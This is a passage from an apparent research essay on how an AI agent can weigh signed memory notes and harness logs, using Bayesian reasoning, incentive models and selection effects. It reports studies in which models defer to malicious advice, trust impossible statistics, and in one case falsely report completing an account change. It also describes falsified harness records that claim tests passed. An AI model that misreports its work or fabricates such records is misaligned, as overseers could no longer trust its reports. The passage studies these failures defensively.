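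Their new simulations put 50 agents in a network for 50 steps, with X always true. When the agents talked to each other, those that updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust later caught up, and overtook them where the evidence was right only 66% of the time. In some runs the updaters split into camps with opposite beliefs, although no agent in the model has a motive to be stubborn. Each camp had come to see the other as more likely to be wrong than right, so every contrary report strengthened its own view. An agent that reads years of its own notes could fall into the same loop, discounting notes that contradict its beliefs and then growing more confident because only the notes that agree still count.

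### Updating without complete trust

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, come at the question from economics. Somebody tells the agent how a source works, in the form of a table σ that gives the chance of each message in each state of the world. The agent isn't sure that the source really works that way. It has trust τ in σ and gives the remaining 1 − τ to an alternative table ρ. It then applies Bayes's rule to the mixture:

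chance of a message = τ × (its chance under σ) + (1 − τ) × (its chance under ρ)

The truth-teller or randomizer is an example, with τ = 0.9, σ for the truth-teller and ρ for the coin. So is the pile of unsigned notes, with τ = 0.8, σ for the signer and ρ for whoever planted the rest. A signature therefore removes one source of doubt, about where the message came from, and leaves another of exactly the same mathematical form, about whether the signer follows the procedure it is supposed to follow. (One of Noor and Yang's own examples has a sender who may be strategic and always reports the convenient message; such motives get a section of their own below.)

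Each message changes trust in σ, raising it only if the message was more likely under σ than under ρ. Noor and Yang illustrate this with text messages asking for money. Such a text from a family member suggests that the person may be in trouble, while one from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask, suggests a scam.

The ratio a/b is not always enough. Compare an ordinary note, for which a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, with an unusual one, for which a is 0.019 and b is 0.001. The ratio is 19 in both cases. Suppose the agent has trust of 0.9 in these figures, and thinks that otherwise the signer has broken down and signs either note half the time. The effective ratio is about 9.5 for the ordinary note but only 1.3 for the unusual one, because a broken signer is by far the most likely source of the unusual note. An agent with complete trust would treat the two notes alike, and Noor and Yang prove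 that this property defines complete trust. They list the conditions on choice that together amount to Bayesian updating on σ, drop only the one under which a message's general rarity makes no difference, and show that the agent must then be updating on a mixture of the above form.

Noor and Yang conclude that an agent who doubts a source should consider more hypotheses about how the source works, and has no reason to abandon Bayes's rule. That seems right, and it counts against Olsson's shortcut, though not against his idea that trust should respond to what a source says. But the theorem doesn't determine what τ and ρ should be. It also covers only a single message and holds τ and ρ fixed while the advertised table varies, though Noor and Yang admit that a sender's choice of what to advertise could itself be revealing. Their model also produces a form of confirmation bias, like the distrust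 of the honest warning about the disk. This bias is rational given the agent's doubts, even though the warning is true.

### Several notes from one signer

Suppose the agent finds ten signed notes, each asserting that the backup is good and each with a ratio of 19. The agent can multiply the ten ratios, which gives odds of about six trillion to one, only if the notes are independent given the facts. Bovens and Hartmann define this to mean that, given whether a claim is true, the chance that a source reports it does not depend on what the other sources report. The nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot made the same assumption in his formula for agreeing witnesses, which requires the causes of truth and error in one witness to be completely independent of those in the other (*Exposition de la théorie des chances et des probabilités*, English translation, 2019).

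Notes from one signer rarely meet this condition. If the session whose backup program lacked permission to read one folder runs the same program the next day, it will skip that folder again and sign the same false note. Suppose that when the backup is bad, there is a 0.04 chance that this fault is present and causes a false "X" every time, and that the rest of b, about 0.01, comes from unrelated slips. The first note still has a ratio of 19. But if the first note is false, the second has a 0.80 probability of being false too, so its ratio is only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Together the two notes raise the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.957, whereas two independent notes would raise it to 0.997. Because the fault alone produces a false "X" with probability 0.04, no number of notes can raise the combined ratio above 1/0.04, or 25, which limits the agent's credence to about 0.96.

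A note that only copies an earlier one has a ratio of 1. D'Agostini notes that evidence that follows automatically from other evidence is superfluous. A second opinion from a different party may also add less than it seems to. When he adds a second HIV test to his example, he insists that the test must use a different principle of measurement, as well as a different laboratory, to be independent. Likewise, two sessions with separate keys aren't independent in this sense if they run the same backup program.

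*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) analyzes the trial of the anarchists Sacco and Vanzetti for murder in Massachusetts. Two witnesses, Pelser and Wade, gave testimony that placed Sacco at the scene. If the jury had believed Pelser completely, Wade's testimony would have added nothing. It was useful to the extent that Pelser was not credible. Testimony from a co-worker of Pelser's mattered only because it affected Pelser's credibility. For an agent with ten notes from one session, the best further evidence is often evidence about the source's credibility. An eleventh note would add little, but a log showing whether the program had permission to read every folder would help the agent judge all ten.

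Signatures help the agent avoid counting notes from one source as independent evidence. Ten unsigned notes may look like the work of ten authors, but if ten signatures verify with one key, the agent should treat the notes as a group. Different keys don't show that notes are independent, since two signers may have the same blind spot.

### Competence, observation and veracity

Like jurisdiction, the ratio a/b lumps together failures that need different remedies. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, divide the credibility of an eyewitness into competence, veracity and accuracy. The third concerns what the witness could observe, so "observation" is a clearer name for it. For the backup, the three come to this:

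- Competence: did the session understand what a good backup is and how to test for one?
- Observation: did its check, on this occasion, detect what was on the disk?
- Veracity: did it sign what it believed?

Tecuci and colleagues assess veracity from corroborating and contradicting evidence, and from the source's character, past record and goals. They rate a source's credibility as certain if it has all three of the qualities they consider, likely if it has only competence and veracity, and "barely likely" if it has only veracity. They use these ratings to explain how two witnesses at a US Senate hearing could contradict each other although observers thought both were truthful.

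The three qualities combine to produce a and b. Suppose that competence and observation together lead the session to believe X in 95% of cases when the backup is good and in 3% when it is bad. It always signs "X" when it believes X, and signs "X" without believing it in 2% of the remaining cases. Then:

a = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.95

b = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

Making the session perfectly honest would reduce b to 0.03 and raise the ratio from 19 to about 32. Giving it a check that never passes a bad backup would reduce b to 0.02 and raise the ratio to about 48. Each change removes one term of b, but the other still limits the ratio, so a session's honesty, no matter how well established, can't make up for a poor check.

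*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* tests whether people carry their judgements of a source's bias and expertise from one claim to another. Participants have evidence about one government policy, hear a source's claim about it, and later hear the same source on a second policy. An agent that discovers its signer has signed a false note must likewise decide which of the signer's other notes to doubt. If the folder permission caused the error, the agent should doubt other notes about that folder but not notes about travel plans. If the session signed to earn credit, the agent should doubt every note that earned credit, whatever its subject.

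### From belief to action

How much credence is enough depends on what the agent means to do. Suppose that deleting the originals gains 1 unit if the backup is good and loses 50 if it isn't. Keeping them gains and loses nothing. With a credence of p that the backup is good, deletion is worthwhile on average only if:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 50 > 0, that is, p > 50/51 ≈ 0.98

With an even prior and a signed note, the agent has a credence of 0.95 that the backup is good, but acting on this belief would lose it 1.55 units on average. D'Agostini makes the same distinction between belief and action when he discusses verdicts. He says that if he were 99% confident of somebody's guilt, he would act differently towards a person accused of a crime of passion than towards a suspected serial killer.

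The agent needs odds of 50 to 1 to justify deletion. From an even prior, the signed note raises the odds to 19. The note would be enough by itself if earlier experience justified a prior of about 0.73 or more. Otherwise the agent needs more evidence. From an even prior, more notes from a signer with the permission fault can raise the odds to 25 at most, so they could never justify deletion. A single independent witness with the same likelihood ratio as the note would raise the odds from 19 to 361. Even a modest test would be enough, such as a trial restore that a good backup always passes and a bad one passes a third of the time, because a pass would triple the odds to 57. Making only one of the two repairs to the session described above would leave the odds just short of 50.

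The threshold also means that the agent should sometimes act on a note it doesn't believe. Suppose a note warns that the backup disk is unreadable. With a prior of 0.01 that the disk has failed and a ratio of 19, the agent's credence in the warning is 0.16, so it thinks the warning is probably false. But its credence in a good backup is then at most 0.84, far below the threshold of 0.98, so it should keep the originals until it has checked the disk.

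### Do language models weigh a source's reliability?

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user pushes back, and developers train them to resist. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) argues that such training can't teach a model when to give way, because the training labels don't depend on whether the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with different weights on changing its answer. Higher weights made the model defer more but didn't make it better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. As the weight increased, the rate at which the model correctly followed a reliable source rose from 0 to 97%, while the rate at which it correctly rejected a source no more accurate than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0.

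Yang and Yeung then built what they call a Bayesian-witness benchmark. In each item, the model sees several clues of known reliability, which together support one of two answers with strength p. A source then asserts the other answer and states that it is right with probability r. The model should switch if and only if r is greater than p. This follows from the a/b rule, with a = r and b = 1 − r. The odds on the model's first answer start at p/(1 − p), the source's claim multiplies them by (1 − r)/r, and they fall below 1 exactly when r exceeds p. Yang and Yeung used prior strengths from 0.6 to 0.9, so a source with a reliability of 0.75 should make the model switch on some items and not on others, and a model can't succeed by memorising which reliabilities count as high.

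The untrained model made the right decision 64% of the time. Stating the rule in the prompt raised this to 72%, and worked examples lowered it to 46%. Yang and Yeung then trained the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, that covered the range of priors and reliabilities. Its accuracy averaged 84% over three training runs, and it correctly required a higher stated reliability when its own prior was stronger. Training it only to imitate the correct responses gave 50%. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, went from 60% to 87% with the pairwise method. The trained Qwen model still switched only when r was about 0.1 higher than necessary. Its accuracy was 81% when reliability was stated as a percentage, but 43% when it was stated in phrases like "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". These results come from small models on artificial problems, so they are weak evidence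 of how well the much stronger systems of 2026 would do.

The benchmark treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is more appropriate for a quiz than for deciding whether to delete something. Suppose a model has 0.99 credence that the backup is good, and a source with 0.9 reliability says it is bad. The correct answer under the rule is still "good", because 0.9 is less than 0.99. But the model's credence should have dropped to 0.92, which is too low to justify deleting anything.

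Yang and Yeung also gave the model an independent audit of the source's reliability and then had the source claim a different figure for itself. The correct response was to use the audit, but the trained model did so in only 25% of cases, compared with 46% for the untrained one. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that a source could exploit this by overstating its own reliability. Likewise, an agent that takes its values of a and b from a claim in a signed note, such as "I am right 95% of the time", lets the signer choose them.

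## How should the agent allow for incentives?

A reward for stating X tends to raise b, the chance that the signer signs "X" when X is false, and so lowers the ratio a/b. Other parties may also gain from what the agent believes. An agent seldom reads every record, so the selector, the party who decides which signed records it sees, can mislead it without altering any of them. The earlier session signed the backup note. The selector might be a colleague who forwards a few files, a search program that loads notes at the start of a session, or the earlier session itself, if it chose which notes to keep.

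A valid signature rules out neither lies nor omissions, so the agent has to consider the motives of both the signer and the selector.

### A signer who gains from one answer

Suppose an earlier session signed a memory saying that it checked the backup, and the operator rewarded sessions for reporting a check. A session that made the check signs "checked" with probability a, which is about 1, and a session that skipped it signs "checked" with probability b, which is 0.5. The ratio a/b is then about 2, which raises a credence of 0.5 to only 0.67. Since a cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 2 for any signer that lies this often.

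The agent may not know whether there was a reward. Suppose that without one, a session that skipped the check would sign "checked" only 2% of the time, which gives a ratio of 50. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that there was a reward, b averages 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the ratio falls to about 15. At a 50% chance, it falls to about 4. So even a slight suspicion that there was a reward makes the signature much weaker evidence, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

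Now suppose the session signs "I did not check the backup" and forgoes the reward. Sessions that skipped the check sign this admission half the time. A session that made the check would lose its reward by denying it, so it signs the admission only by mistake, say once in 200 cases. The admission is therefore 0.5/0.005 = 100 times as likely if the check was skipped, and a credence of 0.5 that it was skipped rises to 0.99. The admission is strong evidence because of the same reward that makes "checked" weak evidence.

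A signature also matters more for an admission than for a claim to have checked. Suppose that a fifth of unsigned notes are planted by somebody who wants to discredit the session and always writes "I did not check". The ratio for an unsigned admission is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2), or about 3, and a valid signature raises it to 100. If the planted notes read "checked" instead, a signature raises the ratio for "checked" only from 1.7 to 2. This assumes that the agent is right about what the signer wanted. If sessions that report unfinished work receive extra time, "I did not check" may serve the signer's interest.

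### Cheap talk

A signer's rate of false statements may also depend on how readers respond, since the signer gains nothing from a lie that nobody believes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with a sender who observes a number and a receiver who does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending one, true or false, does not in itself make the sender better or worse off. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing its strategy alone.

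In a standard example, the number, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, s is the share of files that the earlier session backed up correctly. The agent wants its estimate to equal s, and the session wants the estimate to be s + d, where d measures how far their interests diverge. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the value it wants.

Exact reports cannot last in this situation. If the agent believed them, a session with a share of 0.5 would report 0.5 + d. The agent would learn to subtract d, and the session would then have a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the number is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

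Suppose there are two intervals, "low" and "high", with a boundary at t. The agent estimates t/2 when it reads "low" and (1 + t)/2 when it reads "high". A session whose share is exactly t must find the two messages equally good, so the estimate it wants has to lie halfway between these two values:

t + d = (1 + 2t)/4, that is, t = 1/2 − 2d

If d is 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the agent estimates 0.15 or 0.65. If d is 0.05, three intervals are possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. As d rises to 0.25, the two-interval boundary falls to 0. From there, the session would claim "high" whatever the truth was, so the agent learns nothing from the message, even though the two parties still agree that a higher share calls for a higher estimate.

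The intervals are widest at the top, so a favourable report is vaguer than an unfavourable one. Precise wording doesn't make it more informative. If d is 0.1, the agent learns no more from "97.3% of files copied" than from "high", because a session that had copied 40% of its files would also gain by writing "97.3%".

These figures describe the most the agent can learn. There is always another equilibrium in which the agent ignores every message and the session has no reason to make its messages informative. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in it as their preferences become more similar. Signed messages are still cheap talk, because signing a lie takes the same fraction of a second as signing the truth. But a signature does show whose key signed the message,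 which helps the agent estimate d.

### Making lies costly

Signatures can make a signer more honest if somebody later uses them to punish lies. Suppose a session gains 1 unit by writing "checked" for a backup it didn't check, and loses 10 units if the operator catches it. Skipped checks are discovered in 20% of cases, usually when somebody needs the backup. If notes are unsigned, the session can deny having written the note, so suppose the operator can trace only a quarter of the discovered lies to their author. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 units, which is less than the session gains by lying. If notes are signed, the operator can trace every discovered lie, and the expected penalty rises to 2 units, which is more than the gain.

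Real signers would differ in what they gain and in how much they care about the penalty, so the threat would deter only some of them. If it reduced the share of skipped checks that sessions report as "checked" from 50% to 5%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 20. The improvement comes entirely from the change in b, so an agent should count on it only if it has reason to believe the threat is real.

If nobody compares the notes with the disks, the expected penalty is zero with or without signatures. It is also zero if the operator finds the lie but doesn't act on it, or if no penalty can affect the signer by then. An agent that believes every signed note without testing any may therefore remove signers' reason to be honest. With the figures above, the agent could restore that reason by testing slightly more than one note in ten at random, since at exactly one in ten the expected penalty (0.1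 × 10) only equals the gain from lying.

A token penalty for misreporting achieves little. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a second kind of message, in which misreporting is penalized. As that penalty approaches zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

### A selector who can withhold but not forge

A selector without the signer's key, by contrast, can withhold signed memories but cannot forge them. Signatures therefore help to create the conditions assumed in what economists call disclosure games, where a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach, which Grossman and Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981, with cheap talk.

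Suppose an independent tester tries to restore a sample of files from each backup and signs a score, the percentage of those files restored. A colleague who wants the disk space has a backup's score and decides whether to show it to the agent. He wants the agent to estimate the score as high as possible, so the agent could learn nothing from his unsupported word. All scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely beforehand.

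If the agent treated silence as no news, it would estimate a score of 50. Colleagues with scores above 50 would then show them, and only those with lower scores would stay silent, so the agent should lower its estimate for a silent colleague to 25. But then colleagues with scores between 25 and 50 would do better by showing theirs, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and so on. In the end everyone shows the score except perhaps a colleague with a score of 0, and the agent is right to treat silence as a score of 0. So the agent can learn the exact score even from a colleague whose interests are entirely opposed to accuracy, provided that somebody trustworthy signed the score.

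This argument requires the agent to know that the colleague has a score. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye studied what happens when the reader is unsure whether the informed party has anything to disclose. Let q be the probability that nobody tested the backup, and measure scores from 0 to 1. A colleague who has a score hides it if it is below some threshold t. At the threshold he is indifferent between showing the score and hiding it, so t must equal the agent's estimate after silence:

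t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The solution is t = √q/(1 + √q). If a quarter of backups go untested, t is 1/3, so colleagues hide every score below 33%, and half of the backups with no reported score have a hidden one. The agent estimates 33% when it hears nothing, because it can't tell a hidden failure from a missing test. Even if only 1% of backups go untested, colleagues can hide scores below about 9%.

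Tecuci and colleagues define missing evidence as evidence that one expects to exist but does not find. An agent therefore needs a reason to expect evidence before it can draw conclusions from its absence. An append-only log in which the tester registers every score would provide that reason, although a log can't reveal a test that nobody recorded.

### Conditioning on having been shown the record

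When the selector does show a record, the agent must still ask why it was shown that record rather than another. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) explains why. A naive reasoner who learns that a statement is true rules out the possibilities that contradict it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. This can go wrong because the reasoner has also learned that somebody chose to reveal the statement, and that choice may depend on the facts.

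Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall puzzle as an example. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Naive reasoning leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. Suppose, though, that the host always opens a door with a goat that the contestant didn't pick, and chooses at random when there are two such doors. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so door 2 has the car with probability 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern say that the reasoner should work in a larger space of possibilities that includes the host's protocol, the rule by which he decides what to reveal.

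Naive reasoning gives the right answer under a condition called coarsening at random. The selector must be equally likely to reveal a given statement in every possible situation where it is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather infrequently. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which no protocol can satisfy it. The possible statements about a die roll are "1 to 4" and "3 to 6". The selector has to say "1 to 4" after rolling a 1 and "3 to 6" after rolling a 6, so the condition would require him always to say both after rolling a 3, when he can say only one.

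According to *Safe Probability* (2016), naive reasoning is unsafe if the possible messages overlap, meaning that more than one could be true at once. Signed test results usually overlap. For example, "tests 1, 2 and 3 passed" and "tests 4, 5 and 6 passed" can both be true, and the selector chooses which one the agent reads.

Suppose an agent knows that the tester ran ten trial restores and signed each result separately. A good backup passes each test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3, independently of the other tests. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the backup is good, and the colleague shows the agent three signed passes. The signatures are valid and the results are accurate.

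If the agent considers only the contents of the records, it multiplies three ratios of 0.9/0.3 and gets 27, for a credence of 0.96. That is correct if the colleague drew three of the ten results at random. But suppose he was going to show three passes whenever he had them. A good backup almost always gives at least three passes in ten, and a bad one does so with probability 0.62. The ratio is then about 1.6, so the agent's credence should be only 0.62.

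| How the agent came to see the passes | Ratio for a good backup | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague drew three results at random, and all were passes | 27 | 0.96 |
| Colleague shows three passes whenever he has them | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| As above, and the agent learns that at least one test failed | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Agent sees all ten results, six passes and four failures | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Colleague shows every pass he has, and there are three | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

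Coarsening at random explains the difference between the top two rows. There are 120 ways to choose three results from ten, so a random draw picks these three with probability 1/120, however the other seven turned out. A colleague who picks only passes is certain to show these three if they are the only passes, but shows them with probability 1/120 if all ten tests passed. He is therefore more likely to show these three when more of the other tests failed.

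The bottom row combines this calculation with the argument about silence. If a colleague who would have shown every pass shows only three, the agent can infer that the other seven tests failed. The same three authentic records can therefore favor a good backup by 27 to 1 or count against it by about 30,000 to 1, depending on how they reached the agent.

The selector need not have a motive. If a search program receives the query "backup passed" and returns the three closest matches, it selects in much the same way as the colleague. The tester could prevent the problem by signing one statement that lists all ten results, so nobody could show the passes without the failures.

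Tecuci and colleagues argue that ordinary Bayesian probability measures how strong the available evidence is but not how much is missing, and recommend tracking unanswered questions separately. The ten tests show that Bayes's rule can allow for missing evidence if the agent models how the evidence reached it. Tracking unanswered questions separately is still useful when the agent has no such model. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes update rules for when the selection mechanism is unknown. As a simple precaution, the agent can calculate its credence under each plausible mechanism and delete the originals only if the lowest result is high enough.

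### Do language models discount interested sources?

An AI agent can apply this reasoning only if its language model detects motives and weights them correctly. In one of three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a noisy image. Each model was then given a number from a player with an easier image, presented either as advice or as an answer the model had secretly observed. Both models, like people, shifted their estimates further towards the observed answer than towards the advice. They also shifted further when the players shared rewards than when the players competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they shifted more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions,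 whereas people shifted about 35%.

In another experiment, models judged products that somebody had recommended. Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker earned from the recommendation. They compared the models' judgements with a rational model from psychology, which assumes that speakers favour recommendations with a high joint reward:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

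Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. A rational listener infers the product's quality from the recommendation, in effect using the speaker's motives to calculate a and b. A selfish speaker with a large commission would recommend the product whether it was good or bad, so the ratio is near 1.

Four large language models without extended reasoning followed the rational model closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with correlations of 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues fitted the rational model to each language model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives, so the correlations measure consistency, and a model that rated the wrong speakers as trustworthy could still score well.

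The consistency mostly disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to at most 0.31. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details distracted them from the motive.

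Newer models show a similar gap between what they can judge and what they do. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on finding a safe download, choosing an online listing and picking a code change to accept. Without advice, the models' average success rate was between 67% and 74%. When another model gave malicious advice, it fell by 41 points on average. Yet when the models were asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, their average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. With only 24 tasks, the figures for single models are rough, but the success rate dropped in all six.

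Robinson and colleagues then built a program that keeps the advice away from the model's own decision. It asks the model separately for its own choice and for a rating of the advised action, without showing the model the adviser's words. The program uses the rating to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, and follows the adviser only if that estimate exceeds the model's normal success rate. The program recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice, twice as many as a written warning that the advice might be manipulative did.

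However, the program also removed 17 of the 20 points that models gained from helpful advice. The update rule explains much of this loss. The estimate starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.5 + 0.25v² after one piece of advice with a positive rating, so it exceeds a normal success rate of 0.7 only if v is about 0.9 or more. The program therefore mostly ignores the adviser in tasks with a single decision. That is reasonable protection when the adviser's motives are unknown, but it does little to distinguish good advisers from bad ones.

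*Correction or Manipulation?*, by Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), measures that ability separately from general stubbornness. Simulated users disputed the answers of seven models, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, and offered no reasons. Basta and colleagues recorded the rate H at which a model gave way to a correct user and the rate F at which it gave way to a mistaken one. They then calculated a score from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

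d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way equally often to users who are right and users who are wrong scores 0, no matter how often it gives way. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong.

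Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user named a textbook, although they couldn't consult it, and four became worse at telling correct users from mistaken ones. Stronger wording had little effect. Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that survived re-examination. This made two of them less likely to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong. Only Llama became better at telling correct users from mistaken ones, partly because it had been giving in almost every time.

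Signers can also exploit the appearance of rigour. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models combined conflicting estimates from four sources in a workplace chat. In one scenario, an analyst described a plausible method and reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, which is impossibly small for that sample. The models almost always spotted the flaw when asked to review this claim alone, but they seldom questioned it in the chat. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Even when a prompt listed the exact checks to make, no model trusted the impossible figures less without also trusting valid figures less.

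Models may also be too charitable about motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of human ratings of four motives with ratings by Gemma 4 12B and several Claude models. If models judge signers the same way, an agent will set b too low for those with a reason to lie.

Models did better when they had a message that the interested party could not write. In a second study by Basta and colleagues, customers asked a support agent to change the email address on an account, and the agent's policy allowed this only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without that confirmation, however hard the customer pressed. They included Llama, which had given up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule 58 times, mostly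 after customers claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but it falsely reported making the change in 20% of the cases where the customer was verified.

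## Who can tell that an authentic record is false or incomplete?

Most models in the last study followed the rule on email changes because it made them wait for a system message that the customer could not write. An agent that reads its own memory rarely has anything like that message. A harness, the software that runs a language model as an agent and calls tools for it, usually also records what happened. If the harness signs that record, the signature comes from the software whose actions the record describes.

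In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether someone who was not present at a run can check an authentic record of it. They considered three parties that might check it: the harness itself, a reader who has only the record, and a second writer, which is outside the harness's control and keeps its own record of the same events.

### Seals

A seal is a hash chain, checksum or signature that a record's own writer computes over it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, and one of these adds a seal, a checksum that the same software computes. The other 13 keep no such log. Language models read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model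 from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. Human judges who rechecked that framework, without knowing what the models had decided, agreed with the original verdict. Two people also rechecked 33 other verdicts from the same audit and agreed with 26, just short of the researchers' 80% target.

In the next experiment, the researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, claiming that all the tests had passed on a second run. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because it detects only later changes, and these records were false when they were written. A signature would have verified for the same reason.

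Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, and 19 of the records had at least one gap. Every statement in such a record can be true, and the steps still follow in a sensible order. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33.

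### What readers notice

To test readers, the researchers had five harnesses run 14 programming tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the 140 records. Each record came with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

The readers correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs respectively, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. A majority of the five human readers named it in 11 of 14 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs with only the two outside items, and still in 91% with only the record, so it did not need the outside items.

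The models were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a mechanical rule sorted each quotation by its author. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even from tool output that the harness had filed. By this lenient standard, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations were corroborated, but the models estimated 87%, 96% and 94%, which was 18, 55 and 46 points too high. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and they found 30. An agent that trusts a memory because it seems well supported may also be overestimating how much of its evidence is corroborated.

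The researchers also made 115 altered copies of records, each with one item removed, changed or added. In some, a failing test became a passing one. They revised the script that made the changes until a model shown both versions side by side could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance, so the results apply to careful alterations. Each reader then judged every copy without seeing the other version. For the human row, three people judged each copy and the majority judgment counted.

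| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "altered" | Credence that the record is clean after the verdict "unaltered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.3 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 3.8 | 0.59 |

The last two columns apply the a/b rule to these rates, with a prior of 0.5 that the record is clean. An objection from Claude Sonnet 5 is fairly strong evidence of alteration, but no reader's approval is strong evidence that a record is clean. Gemini's approval is the strongest of these only because Gemini labels so many records as altered, including two in five of the clean ones.

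Omissions were harder still to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful accounts of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, and 8 of the 14 with a missing reply. Claude Sonnet 5 did object to the invented sentence in all 14 records that contained it, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An agent that loads its notes at the start of a session usually wants to know what happened, so it is likely to trust them as Claude Sonnet 5 did when asked that question.

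### Comparing two records of the same run

Every harness has to send requests to the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues keep a second record of what happens at these two points. It logs every request to the model and every reply, along with every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer. A process outside the harness writes these entries to a ledger, links them in a hash chain, and gets a public service to timestamp the latest one.

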